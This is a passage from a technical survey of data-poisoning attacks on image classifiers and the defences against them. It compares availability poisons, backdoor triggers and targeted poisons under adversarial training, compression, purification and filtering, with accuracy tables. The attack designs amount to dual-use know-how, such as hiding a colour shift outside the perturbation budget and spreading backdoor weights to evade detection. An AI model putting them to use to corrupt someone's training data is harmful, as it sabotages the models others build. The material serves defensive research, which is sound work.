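| 8/255 | 4/255 | 89.5% | 88.6% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| 16/255 | 0 | 94.7% | 16.8% | 19.5% | 24.1% |
| 16/255 | 4/255 | 89.5% | 42.0% | 23.5% | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 8/255 | 84.8% | 64.7% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 almost completely counters ordinary poisoning noise of 8/255. Robust noise designed for that training budget still lowers clean accuracy by 41 points compared with adversarial training on clean data. When both budgets are doubled, the drop is 48 points.

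The poisoner also cannot be sure what budget the victim will train with. Noise of 8/255 prepared for a training budget of 2/255 does much less harm if the victim trains at 4/255. Noise prepared for 4/255 is only a few points less effective against weaker training, so Fu and colleagues recommend preparing for a training budget of half the poison budget.

Their experiments stop at that ratio. A defender who trains at the full poison budget would remove the advantage the noise depends on. For a poison of 8/255, this is the usual CIFAR-10 training budget, but for one of 16/255, the defence would reduce clean accuracy much more.

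The noise was also much less effective against DenseNet-121, one of the five architectures. Adversarially trained at 4/255, it reached 81.5% accuracy when its training data carried robust noise of 8/255 and 83.3% when the data was clean. Mixing in clean images helped as much as it does with older poisons, and the poisoned images were still useful to the victim. A ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 reached 88.1% when robust noise of 8/255 covered 80% of the images, compared with 79.4% when it trained on the clean 20% alone.

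### Stable noise

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Unlearnable Example*, tested which part of Fu and colleagues' procedure makes the noise survive adversarial training. With a poison budget of 8/255 and a training budget of 4/255, the full procedure left the victim with 46.7% clean accuracy. When they stopped training the crafting model adversarially, accuracy rose to 88.3%, which agrees with the ADVIN experiments by Wang, Wang and Wang (2021). When they kept that training but dropped the simulated attack from the step that chooses the noise, accuracy fell from 46.7% to 37.9%, so the simulated attack was evidently weakening the poison.

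Liu and colleagues replaced the simulated attack with random perturbations and called the result stable error-minimising noise. This noise lowered the victim's accuracy to about 30% and took 6 hours to prepare instead of 22. With the poison budget fixed at 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 11.5% at a training budget of 2/255 to 20.9% at 3/255 and 31.9% at 4/255.

These figures apply when the random perturbations match the victim's training budget. Liu and colleagues write that a mismatch reduces the protection only slightly, but some of their results show a large drop. When the noise was prepared with random perturbations of 1/255, a victim that trained at 4/255 reached 67.5% accuracy, more than twice the figure for matched noise.

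### Making the classes overlap

Wen and colleagues showed that a poison can do substantial harm even when it is no larger than the training budget. Their method, EntF (short for entangled features), makes images from different classes share features, which makes them less useful for learning the labels. Their published code first trains a crafting model adversarially at 4/255 and computes the centre of each class by averaging the model's internal features over the images in that class. It then perturbs each image by up to 8/255. Li and colleagues explain in their survey that one version of the method pushes each image away from the centre of its own class, while the other pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class.

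With both budgets at 8/255, EntF lowered the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by 13.31 points. Wen and colleagues report that this drop is seven times larger than that from earlier methods and equivalent to discarding 83% of the training data. This implies that earlier poisons lowered accuracy by about 2 points, which is consistent with the harm that remained after adversarial training when Tao and colleagues measured it at these budgets.

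The baseline is evidently adversarial training on clean data, and Fu and colleagues' results support this reading. In their tests at 8/255, a model trained on a random fifth of the clean images reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the full set. Discarding 80% of the data lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, close to the loss that Wen and colleagues equate with discarding 83%. Compared with ordinary training on clean data, EntF and the defence together would lower accuracy by roughly 23 points.

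Tao and colleagues' guarantee applies here because the training budget equals the poison budget. But if the classes overlap, no model can achieve a small adversarial loss on the poisoned data, so the clean loss can also be large.

The Gaussian example is an extreme case. An error-maximising poison of 0.5 lowers the strong feature's mean from 1 to 0.5, and adversarial training at 0.5 removes the remaining 0.5. The classifier can then only guess on both poisoned and clean inputs, so its clean accuracy is 50%, exactly what the theorem guarantees.

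A larger training budget is a poor remedy for this kind of poison because it gives the training attack more perturbations to choose from, so the lowest achievable adversarial loss can only stay the same or rise. Wen and colleagues report that EntF also works at higher training budgets and when only part of the data is poisoned. A defender can at least notice a problem, since the model will have trouble fitting the attacked training images. Robust error-minimising noise is harder to notice because it keeps the training loss low.

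Ordinary and adversarially trained models are vulnerable to different poisons. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the features that matter for poisoning each kind of model, which are non-robust for ordinary models and robust for adversarially trained ones. They also show that a hybrid poison can harm both, so a poisoner doesn't need to know which kind of training the victim will use.

### Raising the Bayes error

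The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, and it is above zero when classes overlap. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) perturbs images by up to 8/255 to raise an estimate of this error. The method estimates each image's class probabilities from the labels of the other images, giving more weight to those with similar ResNet-18 features. It then uses gradient steps to change the images and make these probabilities less certain. On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 5.7% to 24.5%.

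Ordinary training on the perturbed images gave 28.1% clean accuracy, compared with 95.1% on the originals. Adversarial training raised this to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues describe that result as 21.5% below training on the original examples, but they compare it with ordinary training, so the gap includes the accuracy lost by training adversarially even on clean data. They do not state the training budget. If it was 8/255, Fu and colleagues' clean-data figure of 84.8% suggests that the poison accounts for about 10 of the 21 points. If it was 4/255, the poison would account for about 15.

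The word "provably" in the title refers to a theorem that, with small enough steps, the procedure never lowers the estimated Bayes error of the perturbed training set. The theorem does not limit accuracy on clean test images, which come from a different distribution. A Bayes error of 24.5% would still allow about 75% accuracy on the perturbed distribution, so class overlap alone cannot explain why ordinary training reached only 28.1% on clean images. The perturbations probably also mislead the network.

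This poison may be more useful to someone who controls only part of the data. When it covered half of the training images, ordinary training reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 91.2% from training on the clean half alone. With Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise on half the images, accuracy was 92.5%, so those poisoned images still helped slightly. Zhang and colleagues ran these tests with ordinary training, so the results do not show how well adversarial training would work on partly poisoned data.

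### Adding a colour shift

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, make two changes to each image. The first is a conventional perturbation of up to 8/255 that moves the image towards a fixed wrong class. The second adds a separate constant to each of the red, green and blue channels, using the same three constants for every image in a class. A gradient-free search chooses these constants so that a set of crafting models also assigns the images to the wrong class.

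The colour shift comes on top of the 8/255 budget. Penalties on visible change limit it, but one of them, based on the signal-to-noise ratio, applies only when the typical shift exceeds a tenth of the colour range, or about 25 levels. The full change can therefore be much larger than the stated budget, and adversarial training at 8/255 may not be able to reverse it.

In one set of tests, adversarial training reached 78.9% clean accuracy against the conventional perturbation alone, 42.5% against the colour shift alone and 40.7% against both. Most of the poison's resistance to adversarial training thus comes from the colour shift, which falls outside its 8/255 budget. Crafting the combined poison with several models instead of one lowered accuracy further, to 24.4%.

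### Compression, augmentation and purification

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Several defences need less and work by altering the training images. Converting images to greyscale removes patterns that depend on colour. JPEG compression discards fine detail, where many poisons' patterns lie. Adversarial augmentation applies strong alterations, such as blending images or cutting out patches, with preference given to those that raise the loss. Diffusion purification uses an image generator to remove the perturbation, though it takes more computation than the others and may need extra clean data.

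Wang and colleagues compared these defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The table shows clean accuracy for eight of their thirteen poisons. The one-pixel poison makes a large change to one pixel in each image, and the convolution-based poison blurs the images. The purification method is ECLIPSE.

| Poison | No defence | Adversarial training | Adversarial augmentation | Greyscale | JPEG | Diffusion purification |
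|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 18.3% | 69.7% | 82.1% | 89.1% | 78.9% | 82.1% |
| Error-maximising | 31.4% | 82.8% | 66.5% | 21.0% | 81.3% | 86.3% |
| Autoregressive | 11.7% | 83.8% | 45.8% | 38.9% | 81.3% | 87.2% |
| Robust error-minimising | 25.8% | 59.1% | 43.3% | 66.2% | 81.0% | 82.1% |
| Stable error-minimising | 15.9% | 32.4% | 39.3% | 31.9% | 81.6% | 85.8% |
| One-pixel | 25.3% | 40.3% | 46.6% | 27.3% | 80.9% | 61.5% |
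| Convolution-based | 25.5% | 49.3% | 40.8% | 22.9% | 43.3% | 34.2% |
| Dual-branch | 13.3% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 10.2% | 28.9% | 57.5% |

Accuracy averaged over the twelve poisons other than the dual-branch one is 78.8% with purification, 77.5% with JPEG, 64.4% with adversarial training, 53.4% with adversarial augmentation and 44.9% with greyscale conversion. JPEG is the most predictable of the five, with accuracy between 78.9% and 81.6% against every older poison except the convolution-based one.

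The adversarial training column may understate what a well-chosen budget can achieve. Wang and colleagues say only that they used each defence's default settings. Their 69.7% for error-minimising noise is well below the 88.6% Fu and colleagues measured at a training budget of 4/255 and the 86.7% Tao and colleagues measured at 8/255. Differences in how the groups made the noise and trained the networks may explain part of the gap.

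The ranking of defences also changes with the dataset. On 100 classes from ImageNet, JPEG compression gave 24.2% against robust error-minimising noise, while adversarial training gave 31.7% and adversarial augmentation 51.6%. Augmentation was the most consistent defence there, with 49% to 53% against all five poisons tested, including the dual-branch one. On CIFAR-10 it was erratic, with a standard deviation between runs of more than 15 points for some poisons.

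### Poisons adapted to the cheaper defences

Each low-compute defence removes a particular kind of pattern, so a poisoner who expects it can use another kind. The dual-branch poison's colour shift survives JPEG compression because it changes the average brightness of each channel and adds no fine detail, and its conventional perturbation survives greyscale conversion. AVATAR, another diffusion method, reached 82.2% against ordinary error-minimising noise and 87.2% against the robust version, but only 26.7% against the dual-branch poison.

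A defender can also adapt by normalising each image's colour channels separately, which removes any constant the poisoner has added to a channel. When Wang and colleagues combined this with JPEG compression, accuracy against the dual-branch poison rose from 28.9% to 68.0%. Against the six older poisons they tested, accuracy was between 79.2% and 81.9%, about the same as with JPEG alone. The combination is therefore a reasonable default for photographs of this kind, although the test did not include the convolution-based poison. COIN, a defence built for that poison, reached 72.0% against it but only 19.5% against error-minimising noise.

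### Pretrained layers

Many defenders start from a network already trained on other images. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tested whether this protects them from poisoning. They froze some of the four main blocks of layers in a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained the rest on poisoned CIFAR-10 images.

Freezing the first two blocks raised clean accuracy from 18.5% to 64.9% against error-minimising noise and from 13.9% to 79.3% against the autoregressive poison. Against robust error-minimising noise, it rose only from 17.3% to 45.8%. When the data were not poisoned, freezing those blocks lowered accuracy only slightly, from 93.4% to 90.5%. Freezing the last two blocks instead did not help against the autoregressive poison, where accuracy was 12.4%.

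The early layers of a pretrained network respond mainly to the broad shapes and smooth changes found in natural photographs. Much of a typical poison's energy is in finer patterns, which frozen early layers weaken before passing them to the layers still being trained. If the early layers are also trained, they learn to pick up the poison's pattern.

A poisoner who knows the exact pretrained weights can largely overcome this protection. In one test, poisons made with those weights held accuracy down to about 28%, but accuracy was 45% or more when the victim started from different weights. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a poison that depends less on the particular weights. When crafting it, they keep the crafting model's early features statistically similar to those a pretrained network produces for the clean image, so that the perturbation passes through the frozen layers. They report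 that the poison, which obeys an ℓ∞ limit, still works when the victim freezes the early layers. None of their three training settings includes adversarial training, so there is no training budget to compare with those of the other results.

### Whether a larger training budget is worth it

Against poisons not designed to survive adversarial training, training with a small budget can preserve more clean accuracy than compression. In Fu and colleagues' tests with poisons of 8/255, training at 1/255 gave 92.2% against the error-maximising poison, and training at 4/255 gave 88.0%. JPEG compression reached 81.3% in the dual-branch comparison. Its accuracy is so similar across poisons that it is probably limited by the compression itself, which removes useful detail along with the poison's pattern. If so, compression would lower accuracy on clean data by about 13 points compared with ordinary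 training, while adversarial training at 4/255 lowers it by 5.

Adversarial training does better than JPEG compression against the error-maximising poison, but worse against robust and stable noise. At 4/255, adversarial training reached 48.2% clean accuracy against robust noise and 31.9% against stable noise, while compression reached about 81% against both. If a defender expects either the error-maximising poison or robust noise, compression has the higher expected clean accuracy once the probability of robust noise exceeds about 17%. For stable noise, the threshold is about 12%. These thresholds are approximate because they combine results from separate studies of CIFAR-10.

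A defender can also raise the training budget to match the poison, but this has serious drawbacks for poisons larger than 8/255, does not solve the problem of overlapping classes and cannot cover a colour shift of unknown size. If the defender suspects a poison made to resist adversarial training and cares only about clean accuracy, compression with colour normalisation is usually the better first choice on small photographs.

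The case for adversarial training is stronger if the model also has to resist attacks at test time. Compression, greyscale conversion, augmentation, purification of the training images and frozen early layers are all used with ordinary training, which leaves a network with almost no accuracy under an attack of 8/255. This includes adversarial augmentation, which searches over visible alterations of the image rather than small changes to every colour value. The dual-branch comparison reports only clean accuracy, so a high figure there is not evidence of robustness.

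A defender who needs robustness can filter the images and then train adversarially. Fu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 poisoned with robust noise of 16/255, replacing each pixel with the average of the three-by-three square around it before training. With the filter, raising the training budget from 4/255 to 8/255 increased clean accuracy from 40.3% to 68.7%. Training at 8/255 without the filter gave 36.4%. On unpoisoned data, however, the filter lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 74.7%.

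## Backdoors and targeted poisons under different training budgets

Backdoors and targeted poisons leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. Adversarial training with a large enough budget guarantees a low average loss on clean images, but the guarantee does not cover images with a trigger, and a low average loss still allows a mistake on one image the attacker has chosen. For backdoors, a larger training budget can remove the attack, have no effect or make the attack more reliable, depending mainly on the shape of the trigger.

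### Why an ℓ∞ budget can miss a trigger

The simplest backdoor attack, BadNets, pastes a small pattern, such as a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard, onto some training images. On CIFAR-10, this patch covers 27 of an image's 3,072 colour values, less than 1%, but it can change each by up to 255 levels. With a training budget of 8/255, PGD can darken a white pixel in the patch only from 255 to 247, which leaves the pattern intact.

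A blended trigger mixes a second picture faintly into the whole photograph. At an opacity of 10%, a colour value of 100 becomes 110 where the trigger's value is 200. The trigger changes almost every value, but the changes are close in size to a typical training budget, so PGD can cancel much of the trigger.

Adversarial training can even make a model rely more on a patch. The earlier Gaussian example had one strong feature and 300 weak ones. Suppose a patch adds a second strong feature, also with mean 1. With ordinary training, the weak features together contribute 3 to the average score and the two strong ones contribute 1 each, so the patch accounts for a fifth of the total. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 removes the weak features' contribution, so the patch accounts for half.

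### Adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found this effect in neural networks. They pasted a small patch into the corner of 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and left their labels unchanged. They then compared ordinary training with adversarial training.

| Dataset | Training budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary / adversarial | Attack success, ordinary / adversarial |
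|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.1% / 98.8% | 17.2% / 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 90.0% / 79.3% | 64.1% / 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 72.4% / 55.5% | 3.9% / 65.4% |

Adversarial training also lets the attacker alter fewer images or use a smaller trigger. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, the attack success rate rose from 15.2% under ordinary training to 88.9% under adversarial training. With a single-pixel trigger, it rose from 31.1% to 69.8%.

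Weng and colleagues found the same effect with interval bound propagation, which trains on a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of on images attacked with PGD. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the images poisoned, this method raised attack success from 81.8% to 100%.

To explain the result, Weng and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected each network's output. The adversarially trained network depended more on features that people would recognise, and they conclude that it treats the trigger as another robust feature. This explanation fits one of their triggers less well. That trigger removes the blue from a small region, which people can easily overlook, yet adversarial training raised its success rate from 33.5% to 72.4%. Removing the blue can still be a very large change in the ℓ∞ norm, so the size of the change may matter more than whether people notice it.

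Adversarial training can make a backdoor easier to remove. One existing defence reconstructs possible triggers from the finished model, adds them to images of every class and fine-tunes the model to ignore them. Against a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, this reduced attack success from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained network, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary one. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker had also relabelled the images used to train the ordinary network.

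### Backdoor success at different budgets

The main experiments by Weng and colleagues use one training budget for each dataset. Gao and colleagues instead trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. They added a checkerboard patch to 0.5% of the images, all from the target class. Attack success increased with the training budget up to 12/255, where it was still 100% and clean accuracy had fallen to about 80%. At 16/255, attack success was close to zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%, as is usual with such a large budget.

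The paper is inconsistent about where the decline begins. One passage places it above 16/255, but the sweep ends at 16/255, where success is already close to zero. The decline must therefore begin between 12/255 and 16/255.

Gao and colleagues do not explain why the backdoor disappears even though a budget of 16/255 cannot erase a checkerboard. PGD may add faint copies of the trigger to images of other classes, because this pushes them towards the target class. Training on those images with their true labels would teach the network to ignore the pattern, and a larger budget would allow stronger copies. Nobody has tested this explanation in these experiments. The budget at which the backdoor disappears could also differ for other triggers or shares of poisoned data.

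Defending against blended triggers takes a much smaller budget. With a faint Hello Kitty picture mixed into 5% of the images, training at 4/255 reduced attack success from 98.5% to 4.6% and clean accuracy from 94.5% to 87.2%.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found the same contrast when attackers poisoned 10% of the data and relabelled the poisoned images. After training with a budget of 8/255, two kinds of fixed patch still succeeded 100% of the time, while a blended trigger's success rate fell to 3.4%. Blended and warped triggers began to weaken at a budget of only 2/255.

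Training at 8/255 to resist test-time attacks also protects well against blended triggers, but may make patch triggers more effective. Raising the budget to 12/255 lowers clean accuracy without solving this problem.

### Moving pixels instead of changing their values

Gao and colleagues found a defence against patches with smaller drawbacks. In spatial adversarial training, the attack shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. The shifts are chosen to raise the classification loss, with a penalty on how far the pixels move. Even small shifts can distort a patch, which probably explains why the network no longer learns to depend on it.

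The table compares this method with ℓ∞ training and with random perturbations. The spatial budget of 0.025 limits how far the transformation can move pixels.

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Patch | ℓ∞, 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Patch | ℓ∞, 16/255 | about 70% | close to 0% |
| Patch | Spatial, 0.025 | 84.2% | 3.0% |
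| Patch | Random movement | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Blended | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Blended | Random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |

Against the patch, spatial training retains about 14 points more clean accuracy than ℓ∞ training at 16/255. When training uses random perturbations that reduce clean accuracy by a similar amount, the backdoor still works about half the time, so searching for damaging perturbations matters here, as it does for availability poisons.

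Spatial training has the opposite weakness to ℓ∞ training. It reduced the blended trigger's success rate only to about 80%. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two in composite adversarial training, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and a spatial budget of 0.025. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against seven backdoors, including three patches, two blended pictures and a warping trigger.

| Defence | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success | Highest attack success |
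|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.2% | 79.0% | 99.9% |
| Neural attention distillation | 88.2% | 7.8% | 18.6% |
| Differentially private training | 70.7% | 75.5% | 99.9% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 80.5% | 61.2% | 98.8% |
| Composite adversarial training | 81.6% | 2.4% | 5.5% |

Fine-pruning removes neurons from the trained model, and neural attention distillation fine-tunes the model to repair it. Both need some clean images. Differentially private training limits each example's influence and adds noise to the weight updates. Anti-backdoor learning uses the training loss to identify suspicious images and then makes the model unlearn them.

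Composite training is the most reliable of these defences, but it lowers clean accuracy by almost 13 points. A defender who has trustworthy clean images and can accept an attack success rate of up to 18.6% could use distillation instead, which keeps clean accuracy 6.6 points higher. On CIFAR-100, composite training lowered average attack success to 5.5%, although one blended trigger still succeeded 22.9% of the time. Average clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%.

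Gao and colleagues also designed an attack for a victim known to train adversarially. It hides small perturbations in 1% of the images, so that a patch shown only at test time activates the backdoor. With a poison budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 48.7% of the time against ordinary training and 2.5% of the time against adversarial training at 8/255. Gao and colleagues suspect it failed against adversarial training because its optimisation problem is so difficult, so a better attack might succeed.

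### Filtering out strong triggers first

Zhao and Wressnegger use the resistance of patch triggers to small perturbations to find the poisoned images. Their method, adversarially robust anti-backdoor learning, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary model on all the data for 20 epochs, which also teaches it any backdoor.
2. Attack every training image with a budget of 2/255. Most clean images then lose their correct classification, while images with a patch trigger usually keep the attacker's label. Remove the images whose loss stays low, using a threshold chosen automatically from the distribution of losses.
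3. Train a new model adversarially at 8/255 on the remaining images.

The filter misses blended and warped triggers, but adversarial training can suppress them. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. Poisoned images made up 10% of the original data, or 5% for the clean-label patch.

| Trigger | Attack success after adversarial training alone | Poisoned share left by the filter | Attack success after the full method |
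|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 100% | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| Fixed patch (Trojan) | 100% | 0.06% | 1.4% |
| Clean-label patch | 100% | 0.00% | 0.6% |
| Stripes that vary by image | 99.8% | 0.32% | 6.9% |
| Blended picture | 3.4% | 10.04% | 2.6% |
| Faint pattern that varies by image | 7.6% | 10.49% | 4.9% |
| Warping | 3.6% | 11.52% | 3.3% |

The filter alone is not enough, even when it removes nearly all the poisoned images. With the varying stripes, only 0.32% of the images left after filtering were poisoned, but ordinary training on them still produced a backdoor with 99.9% success.

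The full method averaged 82.9% clean accuracy and 47.2% accuracy against PGD at 8/255, almost the same as adversarial training alone. A defender who already needs robustness at 8/255 therefore loses very little accuracy by also removing the backdoors. Four recent defences that use ordinary training kept 88% to 91% clean accuracy, but the average success rate of attacks against them ranged from 11% to 61%.

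The method depends on a small attack in the second stage, strong enough to fool the model on clean images but too weak to overcome a patch trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger used 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, where the images are larger. The method also works less well when much of the dataset is altered. When 20% of CIFAR-10 carried the warping trigger and another 40% carried decoy distortions, clean accuracy fell to 72.2% and attack success rose to 14.3%.

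### When the attacker supplies the finished model

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents Grond, an attack in which the attacker controls training and gives the victim a finished model. Its trigger is a single perturbation of up to 8/255 that pushes any image towards the target class. After every training epoch, the attacker finds the neurons likely to be most sensitive to the trigger and replaces their weights with the average for the layer. This spreads the backdoor across many neurons, so defences that look for a few unusual ones have difficulty removing it.

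Xu and colleagues tested Grond against defences including I-BAU, which fine-tunes the model with a min–max objective similar to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Grond still succeeded 93.9% of the time after I-BAU, with clean accuracy at 90.4%, whereas I-BAU reduced the success rate of an ordinary blended trigger to 8.8%. When the attacker made the trigger with a ResNet-18 but the attacked model was a VGG-16, I-BAU lowered Grond's success rate to 14.5%.

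These results do not show that Grond survives full adversarial training. I-BAU repairs an existing model with a small set of clean images, whereas adversarial training from scratch would replace the attacker's weights entirely. Grond's trigger also lies within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, unlike a patch. The results mainly suggest that a short period of robust fine-tuning may not make a model from an untrusted supplier safe.

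### Targeted poisons against robust models

Gradient matching, also known as Witches' Brew, is a targeted attack in which the attacker slightly alters some training images but keeps their correct labels. The attacker chooses the alterations so that training on these images moves the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the target image with the wrong label would.

In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) adapted this method to adversarial training. They craft the poisons using a model trained adversarially with the same budget as the victim. They also choose poisons that already have a high loss, so that the victim's PGD search has less room to raise the loss and changes the images less.

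The new attack succeeded 62.5% of the time against a ResNet-18 adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255, using a poison budget of 16/255 and poisoning 4% of CIFAR-10. Ordinary gradient matching never succeeded against this model, although it worked 95% of the time against ordinary training. On Tiny-ImageNet, the new attack succeeded 97.5% of the time with only 0.5% of the images poisoned. Clean accuracy was almost the same with and without the poison, so checking accuracy would not reveal the attack to a defender.

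Zhang and colleagues argue that the poison budget must exceed the training budget to mislead the model about an unmodified target. In practice, it had to be much larger on CIFAR-10, where a poison budget of 8/255, four times the training budget, did not always work. The attack also depended on the victim's network. Poisons made with a ResNet-18 never changed a VGG-11's prediction for the unmodified target.

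The length of training can matter as much as these budgets. Attacks using one poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset always failed after 40 epochs of adversarial training, but succeeded in 62.5% of trials after 60 epochs and in every trial after 80. In the longer runs, robust accuracy on test images had begun to fall, a sign that the model was overfitting. Stopping earlier may therefore reduce the risk without a larger budget. Zhang and colleagues tested this targeted attack at only one training budget, so their results do not show how much a larger one would help.

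### Training on simulated poisons

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* compares larger training budgets with a defence designed for targeted poisoning. The defender creates new poisons during training and teaches the model to resist them instead of test-time attacks.

The defender randomly splits each batch of images into simulated poisons and simulated targets, picks a wrong label for the targets, usually the most common label among the poisons, and runs five steps of gradient matching to alter the poisons. The model then trains on both groups with their original labels, so it learns to classify the targets correctly even alongside images meant to cause mistakes.

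The table shows results for Bullseye Polytope, a different targeted attack that surrounds the target with poisoned images in the network's feature space. The attacker altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255, and the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 5% | 77.8% |
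| Adversarial training at 16/255 | 5% | 59.0% |
| Simulated poisons, half of each batch | 70% | 89.8% |
| Simulated poisons, three-quarters of each batch | 10% | 88.6% |
| Filtering by spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% |

Doubling the adversarial training budget to match the poison's budget lowered clean accuracy by almost 19 points and did not reduce attack success. Training on simulated poisons kept 10.8 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training at 8/255, with similar protection. The experiment had only 20 trials, so attack success rates of 5% and 10% correspond to one and two successful attacks.

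The filter, which looks for statistical traces that poisons leave in the network's features, did best in this test. However, the researchers gave it the exact number of poisoned images, and this attack suits filters because it gathers many poisons around one target. When the victim trained a whole network from scratch against gradient matching, simulated poisons reduced attack success from 90% to 0% and clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3%, and increased training time from 16 minutes to more than four hours.

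For patch backdoors, the defender can skip the optimisation and paste random patches from other training images. Against a Firefox logo on 5% of the images, this reduced attack success from 79.7% to 25.6% and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. Patches of random noise reduced attack success only to 66.1%, although they worked well against a noisy checkerboard. Pasting image patches preserves much more clean accuracy than composite adversarial training, but the backdoor still has a substantial chance of working.

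### Removing the perturbation with a diffusion model

*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) describes a defense that does not use adversarial training. The defense adds Gaussian noise to every training image, uses an existing diffusion model to remove it, and trains an ordinary classifier on the result. The noise hides the poisoner's small changes, and the diffusion model replaces them with plausible image detail.

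To obtain a guarantee, the defender repeats this process with fresh noise, trains many classifiers and takes a majority vote. If σ is the noise level and p is a conservative estimate of the share of classifiers that choose the winning label, the prediction cannot change as long as the poison's ℓ2 size is below

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. The guarantee holds with high probability because the defender estimates p from a finite number of classifiers. More noise can increase the certified radius r, but it also removes useful detail from the images. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, and their clean accuracy ranged from 92% to 58% depending on the noise.

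The radius limits the total change to the dataset, not the change to each image. With σ = 1 and 99.9% agreement, the radius is about 3.1. If a poisoner changes every colour value in 500 CIFAR-10 images by 8/255, the combined ℓ2 size of the changes is about 39. The certificate therefore doesn't cover such an attack, though the defence may still stop it in practice.

Stopping existing attacks takes much less noise and only one training run. When the victim reused a pretrained network that the attacker knew exactly, denoising with σ = 0.1 lowered the success of an ℓ∞ version of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 0%. Clean accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. When the victim trained from scratch, attacks still succeeded 2% to 16% of the time.

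Denoising therefore lowers clean accuracy much less than adversarial training does in these tests, but the defender needs a diffusion model that the poisoner has not compromised. The certificate gives little protection against visible patches, because even a few can exceed its radius. A defender who needs robustness at test time would still need adversarial training, as with other ways of cleaning the training images.
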